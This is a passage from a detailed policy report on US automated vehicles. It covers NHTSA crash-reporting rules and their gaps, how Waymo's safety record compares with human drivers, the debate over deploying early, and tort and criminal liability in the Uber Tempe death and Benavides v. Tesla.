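The current order is set to last until April 2028. It also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal demands for information. The government cannot penalise a company for refusing to answer a demand that lacks a valid OMB number.

In 2021, OMB approved the reports for six months within a day of receiving the request (NHTSA, 2021). It granted a three-year approval on 6 March 2023. NHTSA did not publish its notice about renewing that approval until 4 March 2026, two days before the three years were up, calling the request an "extension". In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on 26 May, NHTSA asked for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed.

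OMB does not appear to have said publicly whether it has approved the renewal. Companies have continued to file reports, including one from Tesla about a fatal crash in August 2026. But a company that missed a report during a gap in approval would have a plausible defence against a fine.

A permanent regulation would be a more stable basis for reporting than an order that expires every few years. The law firm Honigman reported that NHTSA planned to propose one in November, before the order's expiry, which was then expected in April 2026. The proposal would consider covering more kinds of incident and requiring companies to report their fleet sizes and mileage. According to Sidley, a government agenda from spring 2025 still listed a rule to codify most of the order. In May 2026 NHTSA wrote that it was still "planning" the rule, and it does not appear to have proposed one since.

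Even the order's critics want something more permanent. The Alliance argues that reporting on this scale should come from a regulation, which the public can comment on first, and it would accept a national database that replaced state and local reporting. It also wants to end compulsory reports for Level 2 because, it says, NHTSA has other sources. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, wants the order extended, calling it "the only such mechanism currently operative" for getting timely, mandatory data on how these systems perform.

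NHTSA rejected the Alliance's request about Level 2, saying that those reports had informed numerous investigations.

### What the reports led to

The clearest example is NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. Four crashes prompted it, and the agency learned of them through reports required under the order. A local police officer might have seen each one as an ordinary crash in glare or dust, but NHTSA could compare them and see that the same system had been in use each time.

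NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the case, lists seven reports filed under the order. During that stage, investigators found more crashes in Tesla's responses. As NHTSA intends, a short report identifies a crash worth examining, and the agency then uses its investigative powers to get the logs, video and mileage.

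The reports are useful only if somebody reads them. NHTSA expects 9,574 a year, including updates, and estimates that three-quarters will take an analyst 15 minutes each and the rest two hours each. That is about 6,600 hours a year, or roughly three full-time analysts. Paying them is a cheap way to monitor a technology in millions of cars, especially compared with waiting for lawsuits.

### What NHTSA does not hear about

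The order covers only crashes. It did not require Waymo to report that its cars had illegally passed school buses in Austin, where the company reported no collisions, or that they had entered freeway closures without hitting anything. In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to require reports of near-misses, but the agency declined because of the extra work for companies. It therefore has to learn about some of the most alarming behaviour from school districts, police and the news. California's new reports on stranded cars and hard braking fill part of this gap, but only for that state.

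The reports also miss crashes that companies do not know about. Robotaxis carry many sensors and their operators monitor them closely, so an operator usually learns of a crash at once and in detail. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately while others send little or nothing. The maker of a car that sends nothing may learn of a crash only from the owner's complaint, which may not mention that the software was on.

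Manufacturers can be slow to learn of even fatal crashes, as Ford was with two that involved its BlueCruise system in 2024. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the NTSB's finding that Ford had a programme that collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed it to send crash data.

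Under the order, Ford had to report a crash only after hearing of it. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, wants to require manufacturers that can technically receive data from their cars to find and report those cars' crashes. At present, a company that improves its crash detection gets more paperwork and a worse-looking record than a rival that doesn't check for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition in 2026, replying that the definition already covers information from any source. That doesn't answer the objection, because a company that receives no information still has nothing to report.

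During the poor-visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it was studying. Tesla also reported the fatal crash in that investigation seven months after it happened. The summary does not include when Tesla learned of the crash, so the delay alone does not prove that Tesla broke the rule. But it shows that when the deadline runs from the date a company learns of a crash, the regulator can go months without knowing about it.

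### Why crash counts do not rank safety

Companies do not have to report how many cars they have or how far those cars drive, so NHTSA publishes crash counts without the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. For example, if two companies selling Level 2 systems each reported 50 crashes in a year, readers could not tell from those counts which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
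| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes reported | 50 | 50 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 10 million | 20 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 5 | 2.5 |
| Share of reportable crashes the firm hears about | 100% | 25% |
| Actual reportable crashes | 50 | 200 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 5 | 10 |

Suppose firms A and B report the same number of crashes, but B drives twice as many miles. B's reported crash rate is then half of A's. If A learns of all its crashes and B learns of only a quarter of its own, B's true crash rate is twice A's.

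Adjusting for mileage alone would therefore produce a ranking that looks reliable but is in the wrong order. A fair comparison also needs an estimate of how many crashes each firm misses, which might come from matching its reports with police or insurance records. Even then, a system used mainly on freeways would have an advantage over one used in cities. Older and newer counts are not comparable either, because the 2025 amendments removed whole categories of crash.

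NHTSA expects 5,425 initial reports a year about automated driving systems and 3,704 about Level 2 driver assistance, although millions of cars have Level 2 and only a few thousand are robotaxis. Companies must report many more kinds of crash for automated driving systems and are much more likely to detect those crashes, so the higher number is not evidence that robotaxis are more dangerous.

NHTSA says it designed the order as an early warning of defects, not as a scorecard, and that it can request mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for a regulator looking for defects, but less satisfactory for a buyer, a city or a state legislature, none of which can compel a carmaker to answer NHTSA's questions. Researchers who want to compare crash rates must find the mileage elsewhere, often from the companies themselves.

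### What the public cannot read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information:

- the name or version of the automation system
- whether the car was within its operating conditions
- the narrative, which describes what happened before, during and after the crash

The agency keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request. An outsider would most want to read these three fields, because they help show which software was running, whether it was designed for that road, and what it did.

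NHTSA publishes only the month of each crash and removes part of the vehicle's identification number, so journalists have to match reports to crashes by hand. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed a grass median, hit a tree and struck an oncoming SUV, killing its 68-year-old driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, matched the crash to one of Tesla's redacted reports, which identified a 2021 Model Y and listed the status of its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

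That November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes in the United States in which Tesla's filings listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. Redactions again limited what the public could learn.

The Vineland report is good evidence that Tesla's software was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, but poor evidence of the cause. The software may have steered off the road, or the driver may have overridden it, as the NTSB found in the fatal Texas crash. Redaction can therefore also hurt Tesla by hiding facts that would clear its software.

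The companies argue that these fields should be confidential because they can contain trade secrets. A narrative may describe how the software classified an object or chose a manoeuvre, and a series of them could help a competitor work out the software's weaknesses. Federal law also forbids NHTSA to release genuine trade secrets, even to state governments. The Alliance complains more broadly that people draw conclusions that the public crash counts can't support.

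Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that what happened in a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. This is the stronger position, because a company can say that its car crossed a median at 60 mph without revealing how its software works. A witness could have seen the same thing, and NHTSA notes that police records usually make such facts public. The complaint about misleading counts is also a reason to publish more narratives, which let readers distinguish a car that caused a crash from one that was hit while parked.

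NHTSA could act on this without a new law. It already instructs companies to bracket only the specific words they want to protect and to keep their confidentiality requests narrow. The agency could quickly reject requests that cover the whole account of a crash. It could also split the narrative into a public description of events and a confidential description of the software's decisions.

Compulsory reporting has partly solved the problem of crash disclosure. Companies now send NHTSA thousands of reports that it would not have received under the old rules. The requirement works best for robotaxis, whose operators know almost immediately when they crash. It has a large gap for Level 2 systems, because a manufacturer can avoid reporting a crash by never finding out about it. The public gets much less information than NHTSA, which has let companies claim confidentiality for the same three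 fields since 2021. If the permanent rule keeps that list and NHTSA continues to accept blanket redactions, it will be normal for companies to withhold the account of a fatal crash.

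## Has early deployment made the roads safer?

Waymo's robotaxis have almost certainly been in fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same miles in the same cities. It is less clear that they kill fewer people, and outsiders can't tell how safe other companies' cars are. A good safety record only partly settles whether it was right to release automated cars before writing rules for them.

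### The case for not waiting

The strongest argument for early release comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report from RAND, an American research institute. Two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled road deaths under different policies. One policy let automated cars go on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver. The others held them back until they were 75% or 90% safer. The researchers found that waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions they explored.

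RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios.

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer than people | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The researchers estimated that early release would save about 520,000 more lives, even though the first cars would drive only slightly better than people. The 20-year head start matters a great deal, partly because drivers take decades to replace their cars. The researchers also assumed that the software learns from the miles it drives, so cars improve faster once many people use them.

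RAND presents the model as a tool for exploring these assumptions, not as a forecast. If a company can learn most of what it needs from simulation and a small test fleet, fewer people would die because of the wait. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right time to deploy was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse ran a robotics company and had worked on Google's driverless car, and said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the research.

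The model is a good argument against demanding near-perfection, but neither NHTSA nor California ever demanded it. The model is much less relevant to the problems that governments did put off, because a company can publish its mileage, or accept liability for its crashes, without keeping its cars off the road for 20 years.

The early policy also depends on knowing that the cars are 10% safer, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell.

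### How many miles would prove it?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, had calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Suppose R is the probability of driving one mile without a death. The probability of driving n miles without one is then R multiplied by itself n times. To be 95% confident that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, n must be large enough that a fleet exactly as deadly as they are would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

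n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Stronger claims require much more driving.

| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
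| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than people, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulation designed from the start to change as evidence came in. So Kalra, who later made the best-known argument for early release, had also called for rules to go with it.

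*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, contains a reasonable objection to this calculation: developers take precautions that give some confidence in a car before it is tested, and test miles add to that confidence. But outsiders can share that confidence only if they can examine the evidence from before testing, and California did not require a safety case until 2026.

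### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to draw conclusions about injuries. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
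| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

On these figures, Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Nearly half of that difference came from collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The percentage reduction was smallest in front-to-rear collisions, at 48% (88 against an expected 169), probably because even a very careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

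Waymo builds the human benchmark as follows:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and counting only passenger vehicles.
2. It raises the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since crash rates vary a lot within a city.
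4. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the average police-reported crash involves 1.8. Comparing Waymo's crashed cars with human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

Waymo's researchers have published this method in peer-reviewed papers. The first comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, showed 80% fewer injury crashes, and the result has barely changed as the mileage has grown 38-fold.

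Insurance claims, which don't depend on what drivers tell the police, also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Human drivers in newer cars made fewer claims than the average driver, but Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than they did. Swiss Re carried out this work with Waymo, so it is not independent of the company.

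### How fair is the comparison?

Most of Waymo's measured advantage in injury crashes does not depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The advantage in air-bag crashes is also 82%, and that figure uses no such correction.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true rate was probably between 60% and 75% lower.

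Teoh and colleagues used a simpler benchmark than Waymo. In San Francisco, theirs is about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this difference. Teoh and colleagues counted the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark is probably the closer match, but it is also much more favorable to Waymo. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than the Teoh benchmark and 90% fewer than Waymo's own, so it is more certain that they had fewer crashes than how many fewer.

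Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures somebody. But most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. If all 64 cars had been occupied, and their crashes had injured somebody as often as those of the occupied cars did, Waymo's advantage in the IIHS data would have fallen from about 75% to 66%, counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes.

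A bigger problem is that Waymo's cars drive many miles without passengers, and those miles may not replace human driving. Waymo calculated its total of 841 prevented injury crashes as if people would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove. But according to the California Assembly, Waymo carried passengers for only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles it drove between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. If that share held everywhere, and if each passenger would otherwise have driven the same distance in their own car, Waymo prevented about 355 injury crashes. Some passengers would instead have taken taxis, which also drive empty between fares, so the true number is probably between 355 and 841.

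Both comparisons also depend on what companies choose to disclose. IIHS took its mileage figures from Waymo, and companies write the crash narratives. When Jang used an AI model to classify those narratives, the model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which damage records showed the automated car had hit the other vehicle. It tended to follow the company's account even though Jang had instructed it to use the point of contact between the vehicles.

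The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding, so a robotaxi that beats it may still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Koopman and Widen argue that a lower overall risk isn't enough if a car drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's own figures show no such shift, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The IIHS data contain only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, too few to confirm the reduction for cyclists. But Koopman and Widen's point about negligence applies to the times Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, which crash rates don't include because nobody was hit.

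### Deaths

The American traffic death rate has stayed between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At a rate of 1.2, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

The national rate is an imperfect benchmark for robotaxis because it includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. A closer match is the IIHS data for ordinary roads in and around Waymo's cities, where 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six Waymo vehicles would have been in fatal crashes. This rate counts vehicles instead of deaths, so a fatal crash between two cars counts twice.

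Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless or test cars in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. According to the California Assembly's overview, companies reported two deaths between 2021 and June 2026. That figure covers the whole industry, and the overview does not identify the companies or the causes. The count would include a death regardless of who caused the crash, whether a speeding driver hit a robotaxi at a red light or a robotaxi ran somebody over.

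If both deaths involved Waymo's cars, its total is two, and a fleet as deadly as the national average would have two or fewer deaths over this distance about 37% of the time. At the city benchmark's rate, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for ruling out luck. If neither death involved Waymo's cars, the chance of having no deaths would be about 4% even at the national rate. The conclusion isn't firm because one or two crashes can change it, and Waymo itself says that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

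For now, serious injuries are the best substitute for deaths as a measure of safety. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Its cars therefore probably also kill fewer people. However, Waymo doesn't include a crash in this count until it has the police report, so the total could still rise.

### Tesla and the rest

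Waymo's record does not carry over to other driverless cars. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Autoware.Universe is a research system rather than a commercial robotaxi, but both count as Level 4, so the label does not indicate how well a car drives.

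Cruise's record is harder to judge. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes involving its driverless cars that were serious enough to report to the police, but they lacked the mileage to calculate a crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Cruise and Waymo with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and was less favourable to driverless cars. It covered only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

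Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a reliable crash rate for its robotaxis. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

Tesla has long claimed that its cars crash less often with driver assistance on than the average American car. This comparison is much weaker than Waymo's. A human supervises the software and can correct its mistakes, so the result measures the two together. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, and they may take over when the road gets difficult, which leaves the software with the easier miles. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Manufacturers also miss some crashes in privately owned cars.

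Even a fair comparison would show only that a person and the software together are safer than a person alone. Robotaxi passengers need to know whether the software is safe without the person.

### Was it right to release the cars first?

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, responded to the IIHS study by complaining that people expect automated cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the toll of human driving (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). That is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to ban Waymo's cars until they never crash. But most of the rules governments postponed would not have required perfection, and Waymo's success does not show that those rules were unnecessary.

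Waymo expanded slowly. It drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco it went from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. In California, where it has driven 55% of its driverless miles, it needed the state's permission at each stage. Its record there is evidence about a company that started small under supervision, so it can't show what would have happened without permits.

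It also does not show that permits made the cars safe. Arizona had nothing like California's permit stages, yet Waymo's figures show 71% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, compared with 65% fewer in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. Cruise held the same kinds of California permits as Waymo, yet one of its cars dragged a woman along the street. Comparing the states is a poor test of permits, though, because Waymo runs much the same software everywhere, and the risk of losing its California permits gave it a reason to be careful in Phoenix too.

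Delaying deployment would have led to more injury crashes. Waymo drove about 221 million driverless miles in the 18 months to June 2026. If slower rules had delayed its whole expansion by 18 months, it would not yet have driven those miles, and at its reported crash rates there would have been between 290 and 690 more injury crashes by then. The lower figure assumes that only Waymo's miles with passengers replaced human driving.

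Releasing cars too early also does harm. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 and the 2023 crash in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian each ended a driverless programme, and Teoh and colleagues think both reduced public confidence in the technology. Kalra had warned of this backlash. A rule that prevented either crash might have brought safe robotaxis to more cities sooner, even if it slowed every company at first.

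The harm caused by delay is a reason to choose rules that hold back unsafe cars but not safe ones. A permit that takes years to obtain may hold back safe cars too. Compulsory mileage reports would be better. They would not have delayed Waymo, which already publishes its mileage, and anyone could now work out how often Tesla's robotaxis crash.

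## Who pays when an automated car hurts someone?

Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would, but the people they do injure still need someone to pay for their treatment. American legislatures mostly left the courts to decide who pays, and the courts had negligence law for careless people and product liability law for defective products.

### Negligence and product liability

People hurt in crashes usually sue drivers for negligence and manufacturers for product defects, according to the National Academies. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist only has to prove what the driver did, not why. Under product liability, a company pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it was careful.

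Driving software fits neither category easily. It does a driver's job, but the law doesn't treat it as a person who can be negligent. And if it runs a red light, that doesn't automatically prove the product is defective. Florida courts, for example, use two tests for a defective design. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. To meet the second test, the cyclist may have to get logs and code from the company and hire engineers to explain how the software should have worked. A family might do that after a death, but for a broken wrist the experts could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

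Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, considers the problem of proving fault overblown. Courts have long let juries infer negligence when an accident would not normally happen without it, and modern cars record their accidents in detail, so nobody would need to find the faulty line of code. This inference works well for obvious failures, such as a robotaxi hitting a parked fire engine in daylight. But the company usually holds the recordings, so the victim depends on it to hand them over.

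Manufacturers have reason to dislike the present law too. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) concluded that they were right to worry about what juries would do. Smith expected fewer crashes but more of the blame to fall on the product, so that the automated driving industry would bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs than today's car industry does. He thought the costs would be large but not extraordinary.

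### Treating the software as a driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, don't want victims of ordinary crashes to have to prove that the car was defective. Their draft statute, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), creates a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A court could find it negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would pay (Koopman, 2023, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*). A cyclist hit by an automated car could establish negligence by proving that the car ran a red light, just as in a case against a human driver.

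Cars that share the driving with a person need more rules. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman distinguish four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Under their rules, when the computer hands over control, the human cannot legally be at fault for a set period. In a supervised car, responsibility depends partly on whether the car monitored its driver effectively and whether the driver should have known to step in. The rules are meant to stop manufacturers from using the human's mistakes as an "overbroad liability shield".

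NHTSA's 2016 letter to Google treated the driver as a piece of equipment, and the federal government regulates equipment. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that the proposed separate category of computer driver would also keep responsibility for liability with the states, rather than letting it move to the federal government along with regulation of the driver.

One objection is that software makes different mistakes from people. A car might be far safer than a human driver overall and still hit somebody whom any attentive person would have seen, and its manufacturer would lose that case. But a person who has driven safely for 30 years also has to pay for the one crash they cause. A manufacturer whose cars rarely crash would have few claims to pay.

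A more serious worry is that courts may apply the standard unevenly. In Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. They also treated the same injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them. If jurors react similarly, self-driving cars will in practice be held to a stricter standard than "as careful as a person." However, the same judges and jurors already decide product liability cases, so this bias is not a reason to prefer the current law.

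Inventing a driver may also be unnecessary. Soh (2020), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, argues that somebody legally controls an automated car even when it has no human driver, which would let courts adapt existing doctrine. That could be quicker than persuading 50 legislatures, and no state appears to have enacted Widen and Koopman's draft. But each state's courts would have to settle the question separately, and victims would have to pay for the test cases.

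### The death in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 raised questions of criminal as well as civil liability. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at about 39 mph as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to be watching the road.

The NTSB published its findings in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* describes how the system kept switching between classifying her as a pedestrian, a bicycle and a vehicle, and failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had programmed the software to wait one second before reacting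 to an emergency, to prevent false alarms. That delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's distraction by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had assessed risks poorly, cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and rarely checked the video that would have shown whether its drivers were paying attention. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

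Prosecutors charged Vasquez, Uber's employee, but not the company. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case because of a conflict of interest in the county where the crash happened, found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, for an undisclosed sum.

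In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that operator had little control over the system. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

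The Tempe case only partly fits Elish's argument. Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and her job was to watch the road, so she had more control than Elish's term suggests, and it was fair to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down, and disabled a braking system that might have helped. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although Uber shared responsibility for the failure. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family and paid them, so no court decided how to divide the blame between the company and Vasquez.

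### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the blame in a case about Tesla's Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, on a two-lane rural road with Autopilot on. The facts come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. This stopped the cruise control from braking, and the car displayed an alert about this 66 seconds before the crash. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove past a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

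McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. He knew he was responsible for stopping at signs, but he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

The car's records showed that its sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet the car neither warned McGee nor applied the emergency brakes. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he was not paying attention. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded the misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Under the suspension rule Tesla adopted in its 2023 recall, he would have lost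 Autopilot for a week after three or five of those shut-offs.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. The family could still argue that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, and could seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life".

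On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed 33% of that sum and all of the punitive damages.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
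| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Insurance Journal described the verdict as the first by a federal jury in a case about a fatal accident involving Autopilot. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn it, saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

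### Must a carmaker add features its rivals don't have?

Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs had argued that the 2019 Model S should have had three more features: software to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that none of these was standard in 2019. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The Chamber also argues that ordinary buyers would not have expected them.

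This defence is strongest on braking. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the driver behind may hit it. The plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated in this crash.

It is much weaker on keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, and the car could detect that it was on another kind of road, because it had lowered its speed limit to 45 mph. The NTSB had asked Tesla in 2017 to restrict where Autopilot could be used. General Motors began selling Super Cruise that year, which used a camera to watch the driver and worked only on mapped highways. Super Cruise shows that carmakers could build such a restriction, though one rival's system doesn't make it standard.

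American courts have also long been wary of letting an industry set its own legal standard. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried radios. That was a maritime case and does not bind a court applying Florida product law, but its reasoning is sound. If following common industry practice were a complete defence, every carmaker would be safer in court if it waited for the others to improve first.

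Tesla (2025) has a better argument about causation. It says McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and that restricting where Autopilot worked would not have stopped him from speeding up. The plaintiffs answer that he took his eyes off the road because he trusted the car. This can't be proved for certain, but McGee's testimony supports it. The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee and one-third to Tesla.

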